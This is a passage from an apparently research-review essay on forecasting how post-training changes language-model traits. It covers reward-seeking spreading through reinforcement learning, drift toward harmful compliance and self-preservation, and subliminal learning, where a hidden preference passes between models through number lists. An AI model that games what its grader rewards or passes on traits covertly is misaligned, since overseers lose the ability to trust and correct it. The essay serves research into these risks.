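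These cases support a forecast that leading models will often look for what the grader rewards. They don't show how often models do this in ordinary use, because they come from training and testing, and some of the tests were meant to provoke the behaviour.

### How training spreads a trait

Cotra and Steinhardt offered reasons to expect reward-seeking but no way to calculate when it would appear. Researchers have recently tried to calculate this by treating a model's possible answers as a population in which training makes some more common and others rarer.

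Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the basic equation. Give every answer a score s for some trait, such as 1 if the model reasoned about the grader and 0 if it didn't. Let ω be the probability of that answer after a training step divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait, T, then changes by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

where Cov is the covariance and E the average, both over the answers the model gave before the step. The first term is positive if training favours answers with the trait. The second is zero if an answer's score doesn't depend on which version of the model produced it. Biologists know this as the Price equation and use it to describe natural selection.

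Suppose 20% of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader, and one training step makes each of them 10% more probable. The covariance is 0.2 · 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.02, so the share rises to 22%, whatever made those answers more probable. A trait that earns no reward by itself can still spread if it often accompanies something that does, which Soubki and colleagues call *hitchhiking*.

They demonstrated this with an artificial policy that chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. Reward depended only on the quality of the action, but a second trait spread when it was positively correlated with quality and declined when the correlation was negative. They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions with hints that were sometimes wrong, and rewarded it only for correct answers. The equation closely matched the change in how much wrong hints influenced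 the model.

That match is weaker support than it looks, because the equation follows from the definitions and so has to hold apart from sampling error. Calculating ω also requires the model's probabilities after the training step, so the equation describes a change exactly, but only after it has happened. A forecast requires estimating the covariance beforehand, for example by checking whether answers with the trait currently earn more reward, and assuming that the relationship will last.

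### When a rare strategy takes over

*Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, models how that relationship changes during training. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that rely on local skills, meaning tricks that suit one environment. Both kinds can improve with practice, and the kind the model uses more often improves faster. What the model learns in one environment partly carries over to others.

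A simplified version shows how these assumptions work together. Let p be the share of attempts that involve reasoning about reward, and let g be the extra reward such attempts earn on average. If training adjusts the log-odds of p in the direction that raises the average reward, then

dp/dt = a · p²(1 − p)² · g

where a is the speed of learning. A rare strategy grows very slowly because the model seldom tries it, so training seldom has a chance to reinforce it. Meanwhile the local skills catch up at speed b:

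dg/dt = −b · (1 − p) · g

The outcome is a race between the two. If the local skills catch up first, reasoning about reward no longer has an advantage and stops spreading. Dividing one equation by the other and solving gives

F(p at the end) − F(p at the start) = (a/b) · g₀, where F(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) − 1/p

and g₀ is the advantage at the start.

Now suppose there are N environments, and an increase in reasoning about reward in one carries over to each of the others at half strength, while the local skills don't carry over. This multiplies a by 1 + (N − 1)/2 and leaves b unchanged. Let reasoning about reward earn 0.9 on average while the local skills start at 0.5, so that g₀ = 0.4, and let a/b = 5. The right-hand side is then N + 1. If the model starts by reasoning about reward in 1% of its attempts, the final shares are as follows.

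| Environments | Final share of attempts with reasoning about reward |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.02% |
| 50 | 2.0% |
| 90 | 8.9% |
| 100 | 34% |
| 105 | 92% |
| 110 | 99.9% |

Almost nothing seems to happen with 50 environments, but the takeover is nearly complete with 110. The change is so sudden that a developer extrapolating from small training runs would miss it. By the end, both strategies earn the same reward, so nothing pushes the model back towards the local skills.

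The starting share matters as much as the number of environments. If the model began at 0.1%, reasoning about reward would take about 1,000 environments to reach half of all attempts, compared with about 102 if it began at 1%. *Physics of RL* finds this kind of relationship in its own model, where the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's condition before reinforcement learning affects the result, describes a similar "rich-get-richer" effect in its own toy model. Pretraining text about graders and rewards could therefore influence the outcome of reinforcement learning.

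### What the theory leaves open

In the simplified version, the final share depends on the number of environments only because reasoning about reward carries over better than the local skills do. If the local skills also carried over at half strength, a and b would grow by the same factor and the final share would be 1.02% for any number of environments. A weaker condition was enough in the simulations in *Physics of RL*, where the environments differ from one another: reward-seeking increased with variety as long as it gave an advantage on average and carried over at least as well as the local skills.

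Nobody knows whether real training meets even the weaker condition. One commenter on the post suggested that motives tied to a particular context might be easier to learn from, because they draw attention to whatever works there. Another argued that the model should account for how hard each skill is to learn. If reasoning about reward helps only when the model already has the local skill, it may be easier to keep improving that skill. If reasoning about reward works everywhere, it may come to dominate however rare it is at the start. The same commenter pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well between environments. The theory applies to any widely useful habit, so a forecaster can't use it to predict that reasoning about reward will dominate rather than some more innocent general skill.

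*Physics of RL* proposes experiments with language models but doesn't run any. Researchers could finetune a model to reason about reward a little more often, then train it on different numbers of environments, and check whether a smaller initial increase is enough when there are more environments.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) develops the idea into a framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, that describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common.

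The researchers verified the framework on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models, which is good evidence that it correctly accounts for changes in traits. But the forecast in *Physics of RL* that more varied training favours reward-seeking needs a separate test that changes only the number or variety of environments. The o3 results can't provide that test because all four versions came from the same run. They fit the forecast, but the length of training alone could explain them equally well.

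## How well forecasting methods predict the effects of training

A forecast about a single variable, such as a persona or a grader, is weak evidence of how good the forecasting method is, because one success or failure may be luck. Applying several methods to the same training runs gives a fairer comparison. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) did this in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They trained three language models towards each of 24 traits, such as narcissism, cooperation and power-seeking, and measured how much this changed the other 23, a side effect they call *spillover*.

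The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (not trained to act as an assistant) and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The researchers pushed the models toward the trait with a system prompt that asked for it, eight example answers in the prompt, finetuning on 50 example answers, and reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded the trait. They used finetuning and reinforcement learning on all three models, and each kind of prompt on two.

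### Scoring the spillover and the forecasts

Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for each trait. The researchers then converted the scores to log-odds, as Højmark and colleagues did when they measured reward-seeking. The spillover from trait A to trait B is

S(A → B) = (average for B after the push towards A − average for B before) / σ_B

where σ_B is the standard deviation of the converted scores for trait B. A spillover of 1 therefore means that the average answer moved by one standard deviation.

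The researchers scored forecasts with the *Spearman correlation*, which compares two rankings. They ranked the pairs of traits by predicted spillover and again by measured spillover. If no two pairs tie, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Suppose a forecaster ranks five pairs but swaps the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth. Four ranks are then off by one, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A perfect ranking scores 1 and an uninformative one scores about 0. The measure ignores size, so a forecaster who predicts every effect as twice too large loses nothing.

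Ten of the 72 finetuning runs barely changed their own target trait, and the researchers excluded them. The other 62 runs give 1,426 spillover values to predict.

### Other training runs are the best guide

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with spillover from finetuning |
| --- | --- |
| The same finetuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Eight examples in the prompt, base model | 0.67 |
| System prompt on the same model | 0.58 |
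| Average effect of finetuning the same model towards other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's predictions | up to 0.35 |
| Finetuning the same model on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between human traits | 0.32 |
| The model's predictions about itself | 0.24 (0.23 for Qwen3.5-9B) |
| The reverse effect, from B to A | 0.18 |
| Eight examples in the prompt, assistant version | 0.16 |

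Finetuning other models on the same data gave the most accurate forecast. A developer could test a dataset this way on cheaper models first, but the method doesn't explain the result. Using a system prompt was nearly as accurate and costs far less, since it needs no training.

However, one forecast did as well as the system prompt while ignoring the target trait. For example, to predict how training towards cooperation changes narcissism, it uses the average change in narcissism from training the same model towards other traits. This works because finetuning changes each model in characteristic ways whatever the target, which Hunter and colleagues call *drift*. After finetuning, Qwen3.5-9B tended to care less about the user (−0.99), claim sentience more often (+0.72) and comply with more harmful requests (+0.56). Across the 24 traits, its drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between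 the base model and the assistant, so finetuning seems to undo some of the training that made the model an assistant.

Drift makes the best scores in the table less impressive. Models from different families may drift in similar ways, and a system prompt may also weaken some of the assistant's usual habits. To measure how well a method predicts the effects of a particular trait, researchers would have to subtract the drift before scoring the forecasts.

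The examples in the prompt worked very differently on the base and assistant versions of the same model. Perhaps the base model imitates whatever speaker it has just seen, much as a finetuned model does, while the assistant version keeps more of its own character. The examples also failed to shift six of the 24 target traits in the assistant version, compared with two in the base model.

Forecasts also have to specify the training method. For reinforcement learning, the effect of the same training on other models was again the best predictor (0.63). The reverse effect was second best (0.56), though it was nearly useless for finetuning. The persona selection model doesn't explain why two ways of training the same trait should have such different side effects.

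The researchers did each run only once, so they can't say how closely a repeat of the same finetuning would match the original. That comparison would show how much of the result a forecast could predict. Traits are also only one kind of hidden variable. A method that ranks changes in narcissism and agreeableness may not help predict whether a model will identify a hidden city or learn what its grader rewards.

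### Predictions from reasoning about the traits

Claude Opus 5.5 made its predictions after reading the definitions, test questions and scoring rules, without seeing any results. The researchers told it to reason from a particular theory in some conditions, such as persona theory or the geometry of representations, and gave it no theory in others. The correlations between its predictions and the measured effects ranged from 0.21 to 0.35, and none of the theories clearly improved the predictions. Claude made one set of predictions for all three models, so it couldn't allow for differences between them.

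One condition based its forecasts on published correlations between human traits. It scored 0.32, and 0.41 for the pairs with the strongest human evidence. In one serious failure, training towards cooperation made the models less agreeable (−0.52), more punitive (+0.62) and more willing to help with harmful requests (+0.84), all the opposite of what human psychology had predicted. Human personalities also offer little guidance on the effects of training a model to claim sentience, which raised self-preservation by 1.10, the largest effect of a seemingly benign trait on a worrying one.

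The models did even worse at predicting their own changes. When asked whether finetuning them on one trait would raise, lower or not affect another, they predicted the right direction 60% of the time, compared with 64% for one set of Claude's predictions. This fits the earlier finding that models do no better when asked about their own behaviour than when asked about AI in general.

Researchers have also tried to train models to predict their own generalisation. They finetuned copies of a small model on bad advice in one field, such as careers, and recorded the copies' answers to questions in another, such as finance. They then trained the original model to predict those answers from a few examples of the finetuning data. They used 50 fields for training and held back another 50. A model with 4 billion parameters beat an untrained one and several simple averages, but a model with 0.5 billion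 parameters did not.

Anyone who has heard of emergent misalignment could guess that bad career advice leads to bad financial advice, so the researchers looked for harder cases. They tried nine surprising results like the archaic bird names, along with others, but in models of up to 14 billion parameters they couldn't reproduce any effect that a person would have failed to predict. So nobody has shown that this training can predict the kind of result that surprised experts in the survey on emergent misalignment.

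### Inspecting a dataset for signs of trouble

Reading the training data gives a forecaster more information than the name of a trait does. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues wrote more than 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. Each question asks whether finetuning a model on a dataset will significantly increase one kind of failure.

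Leading models that read 100 examples from the dataset did poorly, with AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.65. Models asked about their own finetuning scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. But these models were weaker than the other forecasters, so their low score may reflect weaker forecasting in general rather than poor self-knowledge.

The researchers' own system, which splits the problem into parts, worked much better. An AI auditor searches the whole dataset and reports suspicious patterns. A language model then rates how strongly the data push towards the failure in question and towards misbehaviour of any kind. A simple statistical formula combines these ratings with how often that failure has appeared in earlier finetuning runs and how often the model already showed it. The AUROC was 0.801 on stronger models and datasets that were not used to fit the formula.

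About 22% of the test cases had the answer "yes". A forecaster who always said "22%" would have an average squared error of

0.22 · 0.78² + 0.78 · 0.22² ≈ 0.172

The system's error was 0.134, about a fifth lower. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol received the same four numbers in its prompt and ranked the cases almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.785. But its error was 0.206, so its probabilities were less accurate than a constant prediction of 22%.

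The formula relied almost entirely on the rating for misbehaviour of any kind. It therefore seems better at identifying datasets that cause misbehaviour than at predicting which kind they will cause. The test also favoured this approach because the researchers had deliberately put flaws into many of the datasets, and an auditor could find them by reading. They measured the failures with multiple-choice questions. It was unclear whether using the system to filter training data helped in open-ended conversations.

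The system beat both a majority vote of weaker models trained on the same data and a language model that could see how those models had behaved. This seems to conflict with Hunter and colleagues' table. Part of the difference could be because Hunter and colleagues used the measured effect sizes directly, whereas a majority vote keeps only a yes or no from each model. The choice of stronger models for the test could also explain part of it.

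### Projecting training data onto a trait

Another approach uses a model's activations. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced *persona vectors*, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to find one. The researcher prompts the model to show the trait and then to show its opposite, keeps the answers that clearly do so, and subtracts the average activations:

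v = average activation for the trait − average activation for its opposite

Used as a steering vector, v makes the model express the trait more. To forecast the effect of a dataset before training, a researcher can run the model on each training answer and on the answer that the model would have given by itself. The predicted shift is

average over examples of (h_training − h_own) · v / |v|

where h_training and h_own are the average activations for the two answers. Suppose the training answers average 3 on this scale and the model's own answers average 1. The difference of 2 means that finetuning would push the model towards answers with more of the trait, so the forecast is that the trait will grow. Comparing the two answers to the same prompt removes most of the effect of the prompt itself.

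In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested a related use of such directions. They predicted that training a model on one value would strengthen another if the model represented the two in similar directions. They took 66 values from the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. They then trained four base models on 49 of these values, one value at a time and with two training methods, and measured the effect on the others. Predictions from the best activation-based methods had a Spearman correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, compared with 0.05 for predictions based on the similarity between the values' written descriptions.

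So a program that compares the names and definitions of two values can predict very little about how they interact in training. The 0.45 is still well below the maximum of 0.89, which is less than 1 because similarity is symmetric and the effects of training are not. None of the five methods compared was a drift forecast, so it is unclear whether the directions would have beaten one.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted the directions from the open model OLMo-3 after only 0.22% of its pretraining, and these early directions still steered the finished assistant. A developer could therefore start monitoring a trait long before a model is complete. However, while the direction for evil reached full strength early, the one for humour hardly worked even at the end of pretraining.

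*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure can't extract directions for some traits, although using one from a related finetuned model can help. The method also requires access to activations, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. And someone has to suspect a trait before looking for it. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses similar directions to check a model repeatedly during finetuning, which can catch a change early but doesn't predict it from the data.

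### A preference hidden in numbers

Reading the data fails completely in some cases. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) discovered what they call *subliminal learning*, in which one model passes a trait to another through unrelated data. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats.
2. Have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
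3. Delete any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Finetune a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of these outputs.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names cats much more often than before. The hidden variable is the teacher's preference, and the numbers are the only signal.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why the two models need the same starting weights. Suppose both begin with parameters θ, and a small amount of training changes the teacher's to θ + εδ, where δ is the direction of the change and ε is its size. For any input x, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about

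ε J(x)δ

where the matrix J(x) describes how each output responds to each parameter. Now train the student to imitate the teacher on x. One small step of size η, taken to reduce the squared difference between their outputs, changes the student's parameters by

ηε J(x)ᵀJ(x)δ

To check whether this moves the student in the teacher's direction, multiply it by δ:

δ · ηε J(x)ᵀJ(x)δ = ηε |J(x)δ|² ≥ 0

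The result can't be negative, whatever the input. If the teacher's training step increased its preference for cats, imitating its numbers either increases the student's preference too or leaves it unchanged. If the student started from different weights, its J(x) would differ from the teacher's and the two matrices would no longer combine into a square, so the result could have either sign.

The theorem covers a single small step and does not predict how large the effect will be. It also assumes that training created the teacher's trait, but in this procedure the teacher only has an instruction in its prompt. The two cases may not be very different. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that such an instruction acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar one. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), removing one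 direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect.

The theorem also explains why reading the numbers can't reveal the preference. The same list can teach one model to like cats and have no such effect on another with different weights, so the preference depends on the model as well as the text. It is encoded in small differences between the probabilities that a particular model gives to particular numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys the signal, whereas a preference carried by the meaning of the text would survive a paraphrase.

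A forecaster who also has access to the model can do better. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites a method that recovers the teacher's trait from the data by optimising a prompt. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler method on datasets that looked harmless but carried a preference. They averaged the model's activations over the training data, added a multiple of that average to the activations during test questions, and recorded how often the model named the target. The table shows their results for Qwen3-14B.

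| Hidden preference | Before finetuning | Predicted | After finetuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Neither searching for keywords nor asking GPT-4o to judge the data detected any of these preferences. The predictions were close for pandas and the United Kingdom, far too low for Reagan, and in the wrong direction for New York. The researchers tried a range of multiples and reported the best result, so a forecaster who didn't know the answer would probably do worse.

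Subliminal learning is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depends on the rank of the LoRA matrices, which is the number of independent directions the finetuning can use. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, the student mentioned wolves in 20.8% of answers at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256, compared with 8.9% before training. The effect disappeared when they finetuned all the weights, and mostly disappeared when they tested the student without the system prompt used in training. These results are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only the direction of a small step.

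A preference can also change without any hidden signal. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that preferences for animals fluctuated even when the teacher had no favourite. Preferences for animals that were more popular at the start fluctuated more (correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings). As with drift, a forecaster should compare the predicted change with the effect of neutral finetuning.

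### The order in which abilities appear

Forecasts of when a model will learn something in pretraining have a mixed record. For example, the power law for evaluation awareness is disputed. The order in which a model will learn things is easier to forecast. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026) tests the *Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis*, that models learn skills in a stable order, with simple skills before the combinations built from them.

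One study used 53 simple tasks, such as copying a word or naming a country's capital, and 38 tasks that chain simple ones together, such as changing "run" to "running" and then writing it in capitals. It tested models from four families, with 0.41 to 13 billion parameters, using copies saved roughly every 20 billion tokens through the first trillion tokens of pretraining. A skill counted as learned when the model's accuracy first passed a fixed level.

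The average Spearman correlation between the orders in which two models learned the tasks was 0.81 across 45 pairs, ranging from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to words, then extracting facts from a passage. Multi-step arithmetic came late. Models usually learned combined tasks after learning their parts.

This agreement is more convincing because the models came from different developers and learned from different data. A forecaster could therefore use the order in which one open model learns skills as a first guess for the next. But the correlation partly reflects differences in task difficulty, and many people would have guessed that models learn copying before arithmetic. The order was also consistent only when the researchers counted a skill as learned at a fixed accuracy level, not when they used a certain share of each model's own best score.

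They also predicted the learning curves of held-out combined tasks from the curves of tasks that the model represented similarly. The average R² was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. However, they calculated each task's representation from prompts that the model answered correctly, so the method only works for tasks that some available model can already do at least some of the time.

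The tasks measure skills with known right answers, which are quite different from most hidden variables. A model's ability to name capitals is weak evidence of when it will represent an author's politics.

### Language models as forecasters of experiments

If no theory covers a case, a developer can ask a language model to predict the experiment's outcome. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell which of two research ideas had performed better. Models such as o3 did no better than chance, but a version of GPT-4.1 finetuned on 6,000 past comparisons and given a tool for finding related papers was right 77% of the time. On 45 harder comparisons from natural language processing research, it was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for a majority vote of five experts.

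Newer models can do this kind of task without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (October 2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues had three models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs. The researchers ran the changes and asked five models to predict each result from the code, its current score and the proposed change. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an R² of 0.49, and correctly predicted the direction of the change in score 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5.1 came next with an R² of 0.41, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 0.38.

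All five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations on average. The researchers asked for half of the changes to make the score worse, so the set included more bad ideas than a researcher would normally propose. Choosing between ideas that are all meant to help is probably harder.

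An R² of 0.49 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.70, twice the same model's best rank correlation for trait spillover. The two measures differ, but the gap is large. A likely reason is that people have published a lot about which changes improve a classifier and very little about how cooperation training affects punitiveness. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*. They tested 13 language models on more than 2,600 experiment records and found that giving a model research knowledge could improve its rankings more than switching models or increasing its reasoning effort.

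Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, published in November 2026, gave forecasters the first 20% of a training run along with its settings, description and code. The forecasters had to predict the rest of the curve, usually the loss or the reward, for 682 real runs. The score is

skill = 1 − (forecast error / error from repeating the last observed value)

so 0 means no improvement on assuming that nothing will change, and 1 is perfect.

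| Type of curve | Best language model | Best curve-fitting method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss in pretraining and finetuning | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Reward in reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |

Loss curves are smooth, so a program with no information about the experiment can extend them almost as well as a language model. Rewards are noisier, and about a third of the best model's advantage in predicting them came from the experiment's description and code. Giving the forecaster data from related runs cut the error on loss curves by 39%, which again suggests that results from similar training are the most useful evidence.

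In a smaller test, the researchers changed the code in a way that took effect only after the part of the run the forecasters could see. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly ordered all 36 pairs of runs that differed in it. Picking the run that was ahead at the time of the forecast was correct in only 46% of cases.

Even a perfect forecast of the loss wouldn't reveal what persona a model has adopted or whether it has begun to reason about its grader. The methods also fell short at forecasting the loss itself, because none reliably distinguished runs that would eventually fail from healthy ones.
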